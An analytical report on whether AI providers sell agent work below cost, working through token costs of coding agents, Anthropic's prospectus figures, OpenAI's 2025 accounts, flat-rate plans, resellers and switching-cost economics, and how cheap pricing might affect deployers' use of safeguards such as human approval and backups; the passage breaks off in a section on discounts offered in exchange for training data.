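# Does below-cost AI pricing push companies to deploy agents before they are safe?

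## What does it mean to sell an AI agent's work below cost?

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, editing files or changing records in a database. A language model, an AI that produces text, picks each step. Providers are the few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that run the strongest models and sell access to them. Deployers are the organisations that use agents in their own operations or products.

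Whether providers sell AI below cost is disputed. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* made the popular case earlier in 2026 that they do so to win customers, as Uber and Amazon once did, and that the low prices won't last. A safety concern builds on this account: if agents cost too little, companies may give them serious work before adequate protections are in place. But providers sell some AI services for well above what they cost to run. The same Axios article said that AI labs were losing money on every complex query and that Anthropic's margin was about 40 per cent for 2025. Both statements can be true if they use different definitions of cost.

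### How a task becomes a bill

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of asking Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, open and edit them, and run the tests again. Between steps, the program calls the model again to get the next step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for its coding agent. The program sends the model a set of instructions, the model's output calls for a tool, and the tool's result goes into the next request. Running a trained model, as opposed to training it, is called inference.

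The model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the program resends the whole conversation each time. This makes long tasks expensive. If every step adds 2,000 units of text, a six-step task sends 2,000, then 4,000, and so on up to 12,000, for a total of 42,000. A sixty-step task sends 3.66 million, which is 87 times as much text for ten times the steps. InfoQ (2026) describes this growth as quadratic in an article on OpenAI's agent.

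A token is a unit of text, about four characters or three-quarters of an English word according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the agents' tokens were input, the text going into the model.

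Providers reduce the expense with caching. They store the results of processing a stretch of text so that later calls can reuse them, and they charge much less for this cached input than for new input. Bai and colleagues explain that output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting agents' token use, notes in passing that caching lowers the bill without lowering the number of tokens that pass through the model.

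Customers can pay a metered price for each token or buy a flat-rate plan, which charges a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives a price of $100 a month, with one limit that resets every five hours and others that reset weekly. Anthropic says Claude subscribers who reach a limit can continue at metered rates. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500.

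### One coding task in numbers

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, logged one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks. The log contains 746 tasks with at least one call to the model and 3,723 calls in total, or about five per task. The table prices the average task at Anthropic's metered rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends as a starting point for everyday coding.

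| Kind of token | Tokens in the average task | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not stored | 225 | $4.00 | under $0.01 |
| New input, stored for reuse | 64,748 | $5.00 | $0.32 |
| Cached input | 1,260,672 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Output | 4,850 | $20.00 | $0.10 |
| Total | 1,330,495 | | $0.67 |

For 67 cents, the model processes roughly a million words, nearly all of which it has already processed. Without the discount for cached input, the same task would cost $5.40.

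The figure is a rough illustration. The engineer used a mix of older models, the count leaves out work that the agent handed to other agents, and a few very long tasks raise the average (the median task ran from 166,000 to 835,000 tokens depending on the type of work). The cost also depends on the model. At the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the same tokens would cost 34 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. On Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost about $1.10, including Anthropic's usual surcharge for storing input. But a lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper task, because models use different numbers of tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on identical problems.

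Sources also disagree about where the money goes. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest item in dollars at every stage of a task. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts it at 96 to 99 per cent of token spending on coding agents. In the task above, it makes up 95 per cent of the tokens but only 37 per cent of the bill. Part of the gap comes from the discount, because cached input cost a tenth of the new-input price on the model Bai and colleagues studied and costs a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Woolf's range looks more like a share of tokens than of dollars.

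At metered prices, $100, the price of a monthly plan, pays for about 148 such tasks. The engineer in the log did roughly 324 a month, which would cost $218. That is within the $150 to $250 per developer per month that Anthropic reports as the average across its business customers. On the $100 plan, the engineer would pay less than half the metered price if the limits allowed that much use. It is hard to tell from outside whether they would, because Anthropic's plan comparison gives limits as multiples of a cheaper plan's limits and never in tokens. The same comparison lists $100 a month of credits for metered use as part of the $100 plan, which makes the effective discount larger for anyone who spends them.

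A provider can discount its list price without losing money, though. Leaving the credits aside, the $100 fee would cover the computing behind $218 of metered use if that computing cost the provider less than 46 cents per dollar of list price.

### Three meanings of "below cost"

The narrowest test compares the price with serving cost, which is what a provider spends on computing to answer customers' requests. If the price is below serving cost, the provider loses money on every task, and more usage increases the loss.

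Serving cost is difficult to infer from a price list. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that, for a typical request in their log, handling the cached text took 3.7 watt-hours, while processing the same text afresh would have taken 13. The cached tokens therefore needed 28 per cent of the energy, but Anthropic sells such tokens at a tenth of the new-input price or less. The estimate comes from a model that nobody has checked on conversations this long, and electricity is only one part of serving cost. Still, it suggests that a provider could be making a profit on output and losing some of it on cached input, in which case no single price on the list would show whether the agent's work is sold below cost.

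A wider test uses full cost, which includes serving cost, research, training, staff, marketing and overheads. Suppose a provider sells 100 million tasks a year at 67 cents each, for $67 million, and spends 40 cents a task, or $40 million, on computing. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, is 40 per cent, so it passes the serving-cost test. In the same year it spends $10 million on training the model it sells, $40 million on training the next one, and $15 million on everything else. Its full cost is $105 million, so it loses $38 million.

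Whether that provider is selling below cost depends on how we treat the $40 million cost of training the next model. Someone who considers it an investment would leave it out and find a profit of $2 million, while someone who thinks a provider must keep training new models to have anything to sell would count that cost every year. People who disagree about whether AI is "subsidised" often agree on the figures but disagree about whether to include this cost.

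The distinction also changes the provider's incentives. Each extra task brings the invented company 27 cents towards its fixed spending, and it would break even at about 241 million tasks, so it has a strong reason to get as many customers as possible using its agents. A provider that lost money on each task would have a reason to ration use or raise prices, unless it expected its costs to fall or its customers to stay when it raised prices later.

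The remaining test is whether some customers get the service below cost while others cover the loss. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $100 a month. Nine cost $30 each to serve and the tenth costs $500. The provider takes in $1,000 and spends $770, so the plan is profitable overall, but the tenth customer pays $400 less than the service costs. Flat-rate plans for agents are prone to this. Bai and colleagues note that subscriptions suit chat because typical users consume a predictable amount, whereas an agent's runs on the same problem can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* reports an extreme case from 2025, when Anthropic told users that one subscriber on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars of model use. Anthropic responded with weekly limits. That case is very little evidence about the average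 subscriber, and a deployer paying metered prices may well be one of the customers covering the loss.

### When fast deployment becomes reckless

A high-stakes setting is work in which an agent's error can cause serious, widespread or irreversible harm. Changing a hospital's medication records would count, but drafting an internal memo usually would not. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or reverses harmful actions by an agent, such as limited permissions, human approval, monitoring or backups. For example, Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that a user can undo the change, and it can ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's guide, the undo function can't reverse actions on remote systems such as databases or live deployments, so for those the user has to rely on permissions set beforehand.

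Deployment is reckless when the expected harm to everyone exceeds the benefit, or when the deployer leaves out a safeguard that would cost less than the harm it prevents. The second condition can hold even when the benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 customer refunds a month and saves $5 on each, for a benefit of $50,000. One refund in a thousand goes badly wrong and costs somebody $2,000, for an expected harm of $20,000. If having a person approve the riskiest refunds would cost $4,000 a month and prevent $15,000 of the harm, leaving out that check is reckless. But skipping it saves the company $1,000 a month if customers bear $12,000 of the preventable harm and the company bears only $3,000.

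Deploying agents quickly is not the same as deploying them recklessly. A firm could give agents to its whole staff within a week and take very little risk by restricting them to copies of its data, while another could spend a year preparing a single agent and still take a large risk by connecting it to a live payments system with no backup. Low prices can also make deployment safer, since they make it cheaper to have a second agent review the first one's work. Evidence that companies are adopting agents quickly therefore doesn't show whether they are being reckless.

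### The claim as a chain

Put together, the claim that below-cost pricing leads to unsafe deployment has five links, each of which could fail.

1. Providers charge less than they would if prices had to cover costs.
2. The low price leads deployers to use agents more, or for work they would otherwise have kept from them.
3. Checking does not keep up, so each action gets less of it.
4. More harm follows.
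5. A later price correction, meaning a change that brings what customers pay closer to what the service costs, alters safety investment: the money, computing and staff time that providers and deployers spend on reducing harm.

A little arithmetic shows why the link about checking carries so much of the weight. Expected harm is roughly

*H = N × p × (1 − c) × h*

where *N* is the number of actions, *p* the chance that an action goes wrong, *c* the share of errors that safeguards catch and *h* the average harm from an error they miss. Start with 1,000 actions, a 1 per cent error rate, safeguards that catch 90 per cent of errors, and $100 of harm from each one that slips through. Expected harm is $100. Double the actions and it becomes $200, but the benefit has presumably doubled too, and the harm per action is still 10 cents. If the people doing the checking are now so stretched that they catch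 only 60 per cent, expected harm jumps to $800, or 40 cents per action. Moving agents into work where *h* is larger would do the same kind of damage even if the checking held up. A rise in use alone would not establish the claim.

A deployer that sees a price of 67 cents doesn't know whether the task cost the provider 40 cents or 90, and it has no reason to behave differently in the two cases. If agents are cheap because chips and software have improved, low prices could push companies to deploy them too early even without a subsidy, and the remedy would have nothing to do with providers' losses. A subsidy lowers the price further than efficiency alone would and adds doubt about how long that price can last.

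The price correction could ease that doubt or add to it. A deployer facing a higher bill might withdraw agents from marginal work and watch the remaining ones more closely, or it might keep the agents and spend less on reviewers.

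## Are AI services sold below cost?

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on all computing, including training new models. Its revenue was well above the cost of serving customers and came within about 4 per cent of covering its total costs. OpenAI probably also made money on serving customers in 2025, but its revenue covered only 38 per cent of its total costs. Free accounts and the heaviest users of flat-rate plans are the clearest cases of below-cost AI.

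### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and an amendment a week later are the best evidence so far of what an AI provider earns. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the results for 2026. The table below uses their figures and those of the research firm Sacra. The operating result is revenue minus all running costs, including research, but before interest and changes in the value of financial instruments.

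| Period in 2026 | Revenue | All computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | −$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | −$0.6bn |
| Nine months | $33.2bn | $18.8bn | $1.77 | −$1.3bn |

The computing column combines serving with research, so, as Sacra notes, it doesn't show the gross margin, but it does set a minimum. If all the computing spending in the first half of the year had gone on answering customers' requests, Anthropic would still have kept $7.4 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue, or 45 per cent. The true margin must be higher, because the company was also training new models in those months.

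At the other end of the range, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the gross margin at 85 per cent. On first-half revenue, that would mean direct costs of about $2.4 billion. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in those six months, so at least $6.5 billion of it would have to be recorded under other headings. Computing for training and research belongs there. Computing for free users is harder to classify, because a company can treat it as a marketing expense if free accounts attract paying customers. Moving that expense out of direct costs raises the gross margin without saving any money. However the expense is classified, the margin can't fall below 45 per cent, because the $8.9 billion already includes computing for free users.

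PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an outside analysis made before the public filing, used data on computing to estimate a much lower gross margin for the second quarter, about 44 per cent. Counting all of that quarter's computing as a cost of serving customers gives 52 per cent. The gap between 44 and 85 per cent probably comes more from disagreement about which spending counts as serving customers than about how much Anthropic spends.

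By these two limits, the 67-cent coding task priced earlier costs Anthropic an estimated 10 to 37 cents. This assumes that coding tasks cost the company about as much per dollar of sales as everything else it sells. The assumption is reasonable because Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the revenue growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which are both agents. But it is unproven because Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it processes or what each one costs.

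Neither limit includes one large expense, the share that Amazon, Google and Microsoft take of each sale through their cloud marketplaces. These sales make up more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the partner's share under sales and marketing. Gross margin therefore excludes it. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each partner. If the partners kept a fifth of those sales (an illustrative figure), their share would have been about $2.7 billion over the nine months. Revenue exceeded computing costs by $14.4 billion, so Anthropic would still have passed the serving-cost test comfortably.

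The result is closer when all costs are counted. Over nine months, Anthropic spent about $34.5 billion and took in $33.2 billion. It would have broken even if every customer had paid 4 per cent more and bought the same amount. Its results also varied widely from quarter to quarter. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

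Two other figures in the coverage can mislead. The first is the net loss of $104 billion over the nine months. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of it came from notes and similar contracts that will convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed those investors became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. This part of the loss is unrelated to token prices. The second figure is the adjusted profit of $1.62 billion for the first half, which Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It excludes the shares Anthropic gives its staff. A full-cost test should include them, because Anthropic would otherwise have to pay its staff in some other way. Including them gives an operating loss of $693 million for the first half.

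The results are also recent. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and still less than 70 cents in the last quarter of that year. These figures don't show whether serving was profitable, because that depends on how much of the computing went to training. Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40 per cent for 2025, so it probably covered its serving costs, but it was selling AI at a heavy loss when all its costs are counted.

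### The cost of one more task

An average margin doesn't show what it costs to serve an extra customer. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases planes. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay for that capacity once it arrives, whether or not customers use it. When chips are idle, an extra task costs little beyond electricity. When they are all in use, Anthropic has to turn the task away, slow everyone down or rent more computing at the market price.

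In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion renting short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Compared with the second quarter, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing bill by $4.3 billion, or roughly $1.25 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of computing. In the second quarter, revenue had averaged $2.08 per dollar of computing. Some of the extra computing presumably went to training, and the quarter was unusual. Even so, an agent's work could sell for well above cost in one month and barely above it a few months later, with no change in list prices.

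Changes in accounting will make Anthropic's later margins harder to compare with earlier ones. The company used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that it accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. A higher or lower margin next year may partly reflect that change. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's large purchase commitments could also reduce its margins if demand slows.

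### OpenAI and the GPT-5 period

OpenAI had not published a prospectus when Anthropic published its own, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It would have had to charge 2.6 times as much to cover its costs, assuming it lost no customers.

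Those totals don't separate customers' requests from research. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to separate the two for 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. They had no figures for GPT-5 alone, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months.

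OpenAI first earned $1 billion in a month in July and was earning about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. The revenue estimate assumes steady growth between those points, which gives around $1.5 billion a month, or $6.1 billion for the period.

They based the cost of inference on a press report that OpenAI's gross margin on computing was 33 per cent in 2025. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that meant OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion running its models that year. They assigned $4.1 billion of this to the GPT-5 period, in proportion to revenue, and added $0.2 billion for servers and networking. Subtracting the total of $4.3 billion from the period's revenue of $6.1 billion leaves a gross profit of just under $2 billion, a margin of about 30 per cent. After varying their assumptions in a simulation, they gave a 90 per cent range of 25 to 45 per cent for the margin. These figures come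 from the March 2026 revision of the study, in which they raised their estimate of inference costs.

Most of the 30 per cent figure follows from the 33 per cent in the press report, so if that number is wrong, the result is too. Sevilla and colleagues also estimate other costs, at about $1.2 billion in pay for the staff who run and sell the models, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration. With these included, OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. For the staff figure, they assume that 40 per cent of employees' shares went to people running models rather than developing them.

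The estimate of OpenAI's gross margin also leaves out its payment to Microsoft, reportedly about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. The analysis treats this payment as a division of profits between two companies, though it acknowledges that standard accounting would treat it as a direct cost. Including it would cut the gross margin from about 30 per cent to about 10. Anthropic's margin has the same weakness because it leaves out what its cloud partners keep.

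#### Why gross profit didn't pay for the research

Sevilla and colleagues compared OpenAI's research spending in the four months before GPT-5's launch, about $5 billion, with the gross profit from the model's four-month run, about $2 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months of sales to recover the research spending. The run was shorter than that partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the underlying GPT-5 model within three months.

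The choice of four months is debatable. Sevilla and colleagues counted all of OpenAI's research from April 2025, when the company released an earlier model called o3. Some of that work had little to do with GPT-5, and some of it will have helped later models. But GPT-5 also drew on research done before April. They call the calculation illustrative, and it works best as a comparison of OpenAI's gross profit, about half a billion dollars a month, with its research spending, more than a billion a month.

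Their figures also don't support the explanation they attribute to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic. They have the two men saying that each model earns back its development costs, and that a company loses money only because it is already paying for a larger successor. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have earned back its development costs. Anthropic's 2026 results fit the explanation better, because its second-quarter revenue covered all of that quarter's costs, including research. But one profitable quarter doesn't show that a model earns back its costs over its lifetime.

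#### Free users

Free accounts are by definition priced below the cost of serving them. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on computing in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users. Free users therefore accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the total. Compared with the year's revenue of $13.1 billion, these figures imply a margin of about 66 per cent on paying users and about half that across all users.

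So a company that buys OpenAI's services may well be covering the cost of its own use and part of the cost of serving free chatbot users. If Anthropic's 85 per cent excludes computing for free users, the comparable figure for OpenAI is closer to 66 per cent than to 30 per cent.

OpenAI has also run at least one product that was probably sold below cost. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that its Sora app, which made short videos, cost about $250 million to run in 2025 and brought in very little. They describe it as heavily subsidised to get a new social network started. The sum is small beside OpenAI's total spending on inference, so a company-wide margin can hide such a loss.

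### What flat-rate plans cost

People who argue that AI services are subsidized often point to flat-rate plans. One circulating estimate is that a $200 monthly plan can provide tokens that would cost $8,000 to $14,000 at metered prices. The estimate is hard to check without knowing the plan's limits in tokens, but it isn't absurd, since Anthropic's extreme case from 2025 was even larger.

But $14,000 is what the subscriber would have paid for the same tokens on a metered account. The provider's cost depends on the ratio of serving cost to list price. The table gives the provider's gain or loss on a $200 plan for four subscribers at several ratios. The 15 and 55 per cent rows correspond to the limits for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the 70 per cent row corresponds to OpenAI in the GPT-5 period. The percentages for the two companies are serving costs as shares of revenue. Discounts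 make revenue lower than list price, so the ratios to list price are probably lower. The 2 per cent row shows how low the ratio would have to be for heavy use to be profitable.

| Serving cost as a share of list price | Light user ($75 of tokens) | Engineer in the coding log ($218) | Heavy user ($8,000) | Heaviest user ($14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$199 | +$196 | +$40 | −$80 |
| 15% | +$189 | +$167 | −$1,000 | −$1,900 |
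| 55% | +$159 | +$80 | −$4,200 | −$7,500 |
| 70% | +$148 | +$47 | −$5,400 | −$9,600 |

The light user's $75 comes from Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, who reports that business users of Claude who don't write code average less than $75 a month. The engineer is the same one as in the 67-cent task.

A subscriber who uses $8,000 of tokens at list price on a $200 plan almost certainly loses the provider money. To avoid a loss, the provider would have to serve those tokens for no more than 2.5 cents per dollar of list price, and nothing in either company's accounts suggests a figure that low. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the serving cost. If that cost is 15 per cent of list price, a commentator who writes that a $200 subscriber "costs" $14,000 overstates the loss about sevenfold.

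Whether the plan as a whole loses money depends on how many such subscribers it has. At a ratio of 15 per cent, it would take 12 subscribers like the engineer to cover the loss on one of the heaviest users, and at 55 per cent it would take 94. No provider has published how usage is distributed among subscribers, so the answer is unknown. Few people who need only $75 of tokens will pay $200 for them, so a $200 plan probably has fewer light users than a $20 one, which makes the losses on heavy users harder to cover.

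It is less clear whether Anthropic would make money on the same engineer on the $100 plan, because the break-even point of 46 cents per dollar of list price falls within Anthropic's range of 15 to 55 cents. It would make a profit unless most of its computing goes to serving customers. But if Anthropic is paying extra for short-term computing, subscribers who use their plans to the limit are also the most likely to make it buy more.

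The metered value is close to the real cost in one situation, when a provider has no spare capacity and other customers are waiting to pay list price. Every token that goes to a subscriber is then one the provider could have sold at that price. This opportunity cost would make heavy subscribers very expensive, but the provider would be forgoing profit rather than losing cash, and it could end the problem by tightening the limits.

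### Resellers and open-weight models

Some companies buy access to a provider's model and sell it inside their own coding tools. Their serving cost is the price the provider charges. A hypothetical tool might charge $20 a month and buy Opus 5.5 at Anthropic's metered rates. The fee would cover 29 average coding tasks. If a customer ran 324 a month, as the engineer in the log did, the tool company would pay Anthropic $218 and lose $198 on that customer, while Anthropic would earn its usual margin on the $218.

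A deployer can get an agent's work far below cost from a tool company that resells a model at a loss, even when the model's provider makes a profit. Whoever finances the tool company covers the loss. A reseller can limit its losses by negotiating a discount, capping use, sending easier requests to a cheaper model or charging its own customers by the token. Measuring how often resellers lose money would require their own accounts, because a provider's margin doesn't show it.

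Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Other companies can then host the model without having to recover the cost of training it, and competition between them should push the price down towards the cost of serving it. A host might still sell at a loss to win customers, but low prices from many unrelated hosts are more likely to reflect low costs. The developer paid for the training and earns nothing when customers use another host, so a price that covers a host's full cost may not cover the developer's.

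Many of these developers are Chinese. Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in 2026 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). A loss in such a company's accounts would show that it sold below full cost. It wouldn't show that the company sold below serving cost, for the same reason that OpenAI's $20.92 billion loss doesn't.

Low prices don't prove that AI services are sold below cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) explains that to generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which is slow and expensive. Providers combine requests into batches so that one reading serves many customers. A provider with full batches can therefore have a much lower cost per token than a rival with the same chips and fewer customers. When a provider cuts its price, its costs may have fallen because of better hardware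 or fuller batches, or it may have accepted a lower margin. PitchBook concludes that a price list can't show which of these happened. Nor can Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

### Is inference profitable?

People who think Anthropic is profitable can now point to audited and company-reported numbers. Brookhart and colleagues argued in July that Anthropic sells to businesses profitably while OpenAI loses money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable and cites $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Cash flow is a generous measure because it excludes pay in shares. Comparing revenue with total spending on computing gives better evidence, since the result doesn't depend on how Anthropic divides its spending between serving customers and research.

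Sceptics argue that a provider can't stop training new models, so gross margin, which excludes training, describes a business that couldn't last. GPT-5's short run as OpenAI's leading model supports them. They are right about full cost, and OpenAI's prices in 2025 were unsustainable without investors for this reason. But the cost of training doesn't make a profitable task unprofitable. If OpenAI had served fewer paying customers in 2025, its loss would have been larger, because it would have had less gross profit to put towards the same research.

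The other reply is that the companies supplying the computing may be subsidising it. Amazon and Google finance Anthropic, distribute its models and sell it computing power, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic discloses neither what it pays each of them nor its contracts with them. Similarly, Cape Fear Advisors report that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. If a supplier charges less than the market price because it owns part of its customer, the subsidy is in the supplier's accounts and the provider's margin looks higher than it should. There is no direct evidence of this at Anthropic, and the expensive short-term computing it bought in the third quarter suggests that it doesn't get all its computing at a discount. Paying the market price would have eliminated Anthropic's margin on serving in the first half only if that price was at least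 1.8 times what it paid.

The evidence that Anthropic sells above serving cost is therefore strong. The evidence for OpenAI is reasonable but second-hand, and all of it is from 2025. It may be out of date, since the amount Anthropic earned for each dollar it spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents to $2.08 within two quarters.

| Seller | Test | Result | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
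| Anthropic, all customers, January to September 2026 | Serving cost | Above cost: all computing came to 57% of revenue | Strong: company filing, unaudited for 2026 |
| Anthropic, same period | Full cost | About 4% short, with a profit in one quarter of three | Strong: same filing |
| OpenAI, all customers, August to December 2025 | Serving cost | Probably above: margin of about 30%, or 10% after Microsoft's share | Moderate: Sevilla and colleagues' estimate from press reports |
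| OpenAI, 2025 | Full cost | Far below: revenue covered 38% of costs | Fairly strong: leaked accounts that the *Financial Times* verified |
| OpenAI's free users, 2025 | Some customers below cost | Below cost by about $4bn | Moderate: press reports |
| Heaviest users of $200 plans | Some customers below cost | Below cost at any plausible ratio | Moderate for such a user, none on how many exist |
| $200 plans as a whole | Serving cost | Unknown | Weak: no published distribution of use |
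| Resellers with flat fees | Serving cost | Below cost for heavy users who pay a low fee | Weak: arithmetic from list prices |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Serving cost | Probably at or above cost | Weak: reasoning from competition |
| Chinese developers | Full cost | Unknown | Weak: low prices alone can't show it |

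## Why would a company sell AI below cost?

Providers might sell AI at a loss for several reasons, each of which makes sense only under particular conditions. One reason, which economists have studied in detail, is to win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

### Customers who find it costly to leave

A switching cost is the money or effort a customer needs to move to another seller. A deployer that changes provider may have to rewrite its agents' instructions, reconnect the agents to its systems and test everything again. Switching costs let sellers charge existing customers more, so sellers compete for new customers with low opening prices, according to *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005).

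*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) gives the simplest version of the argument. Two identical providers compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second. Suppose it costs a provider $10 per period to serve the customer, and it costs the customer $6 to switch providers.

In the second period, the rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money, and the customer would have to spend another $6 to switch. The current provider can charge just under $16, keep the customer and make a profit of $6. In the first period, both providers know that the winner will earn that $6 later. If one offers $10, the other can offer $9 and still come out $5 ahead over the two periods. The bidding stops at $4, where the $6 loss in the first period cancels the later profit.

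The customer pays $4 in the first period and $16 in the second. The $20 total equals the cost of providing service for both periods, and Farrell and Klemperer write that there is "nothing predatory" about the low opening price.

If customers can switch freely, providers have no reason to open with a price below cost. A provider that tries to charge more than $10 in the second period loses the customer, so it can't recover an opening discount later, and both providers charge $10 throughout. A provider that opens at $4 because it wrongly expects customers to be stuck loses $6 and never recovers it. The table adds two variations on this calculation.

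| Case | Opening price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs $6 | $4 | $16 |
| Switching is free | $10 | $10 |
| Switching costs $6, but half the customers stop using agents after the first period | $7 | $16 |
| Switching costs $6, and serving cost falls to $5 in the second period | $4 | $11 |

In the last row, the later price of $11 is only $1 above the initial cost of service but more than twice the provider's current cost. When costs fall as fast as they have in AI, customers could be paying a large markup because they are locked in, without seeing a sharp price rise.

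Farrell and Klemperer also warn that very low opening prices may attract customers who won't buy anything once the offer ends. Consumer AI in India offers a partial test. According to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan, and Google gave customers of the phone company Reliance Jio up to 18 months of Gemini Pro. The AI search company Perplexity made a similar offer through another phone company, Airtel. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India* reports that India's share of Perplexity's daily users then rose from 7 per cent to more than a third. But only 20 per cent of Perplexity's monthly users in India opened the app daily, compared with 46 per cent of ChatGPT's, and people who rarely open an app have little reason to stay when the free year ends.

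In the simple model, a customer always buys one unit. When customers can choose the quantity, Farrell and Klemperer report, they buy too much while the price is low and too little once it rises. For example, a company would pay $4 to have an agent do a task worth $7 to it, even though the task costs the AI provider $10 to serve. So even if the later markup offsets the discount, the discount could lead companies to use agents for work that is worth less than it costs to provide.

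Providers also mostly publish one price list for everybody, so they can't charge new customers $4 and old ones $16. Klemperer explains that the single price is a compromise between attracting newcomers and profiting from existing customers. The price is lower in a fast-growing market because newcomers matter more there. On this account, slower growth would put upward pressure on AI prices, even if investors were still willing to accept losses.

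### Developers, and learning from use

A provider may also sell cheaply to software developers because the products they build will attract other users. Economists call this an indirect network effect. Klemperer gives the example of computer hardware. When more people use a machine, companies write more software for it, which makes the machine more attractive to the next user. A provider could recover its losses this way if developers' tools work best, or only, with its models.

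That condition looks weak for AI models sold by the token. Meta, a recent entrant to this market, tells developers on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page that they can point software written for OpenAI's models at Meta's instead. If rivals can make their services compatible this easily, one provider's spending to attract developers may benefit the others. A provider's own coding agent could keep users better than its raw model does, because people build habits and settings around it.

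Selling below cost may also help a provider learn from use. Engineers can see where agents fail, what customers ask for and how to serve them more cheaply. But a provider also learns from customers who pay full price, so a discount is worthwhile only if the extra customers teach it something new. That is more plausible for a small entrant than for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The provider also has to keep the lessons from rivals long enough to recover the cost of the discount. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, gives a discouraging example. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for 55 cents.

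### Discounts in exchange for data

Meta's *Models* page describes a "Contributor" tier that gives developers a heavy discount if they let Meta train future models on what they send and receive. For Muse Spark 1.3, these customers pay $0.10 per million tokens of new input, $0.002 for cached input and $0.20 for output, while customers who keep their data private pay $1.25, $0.15 and $4.25.

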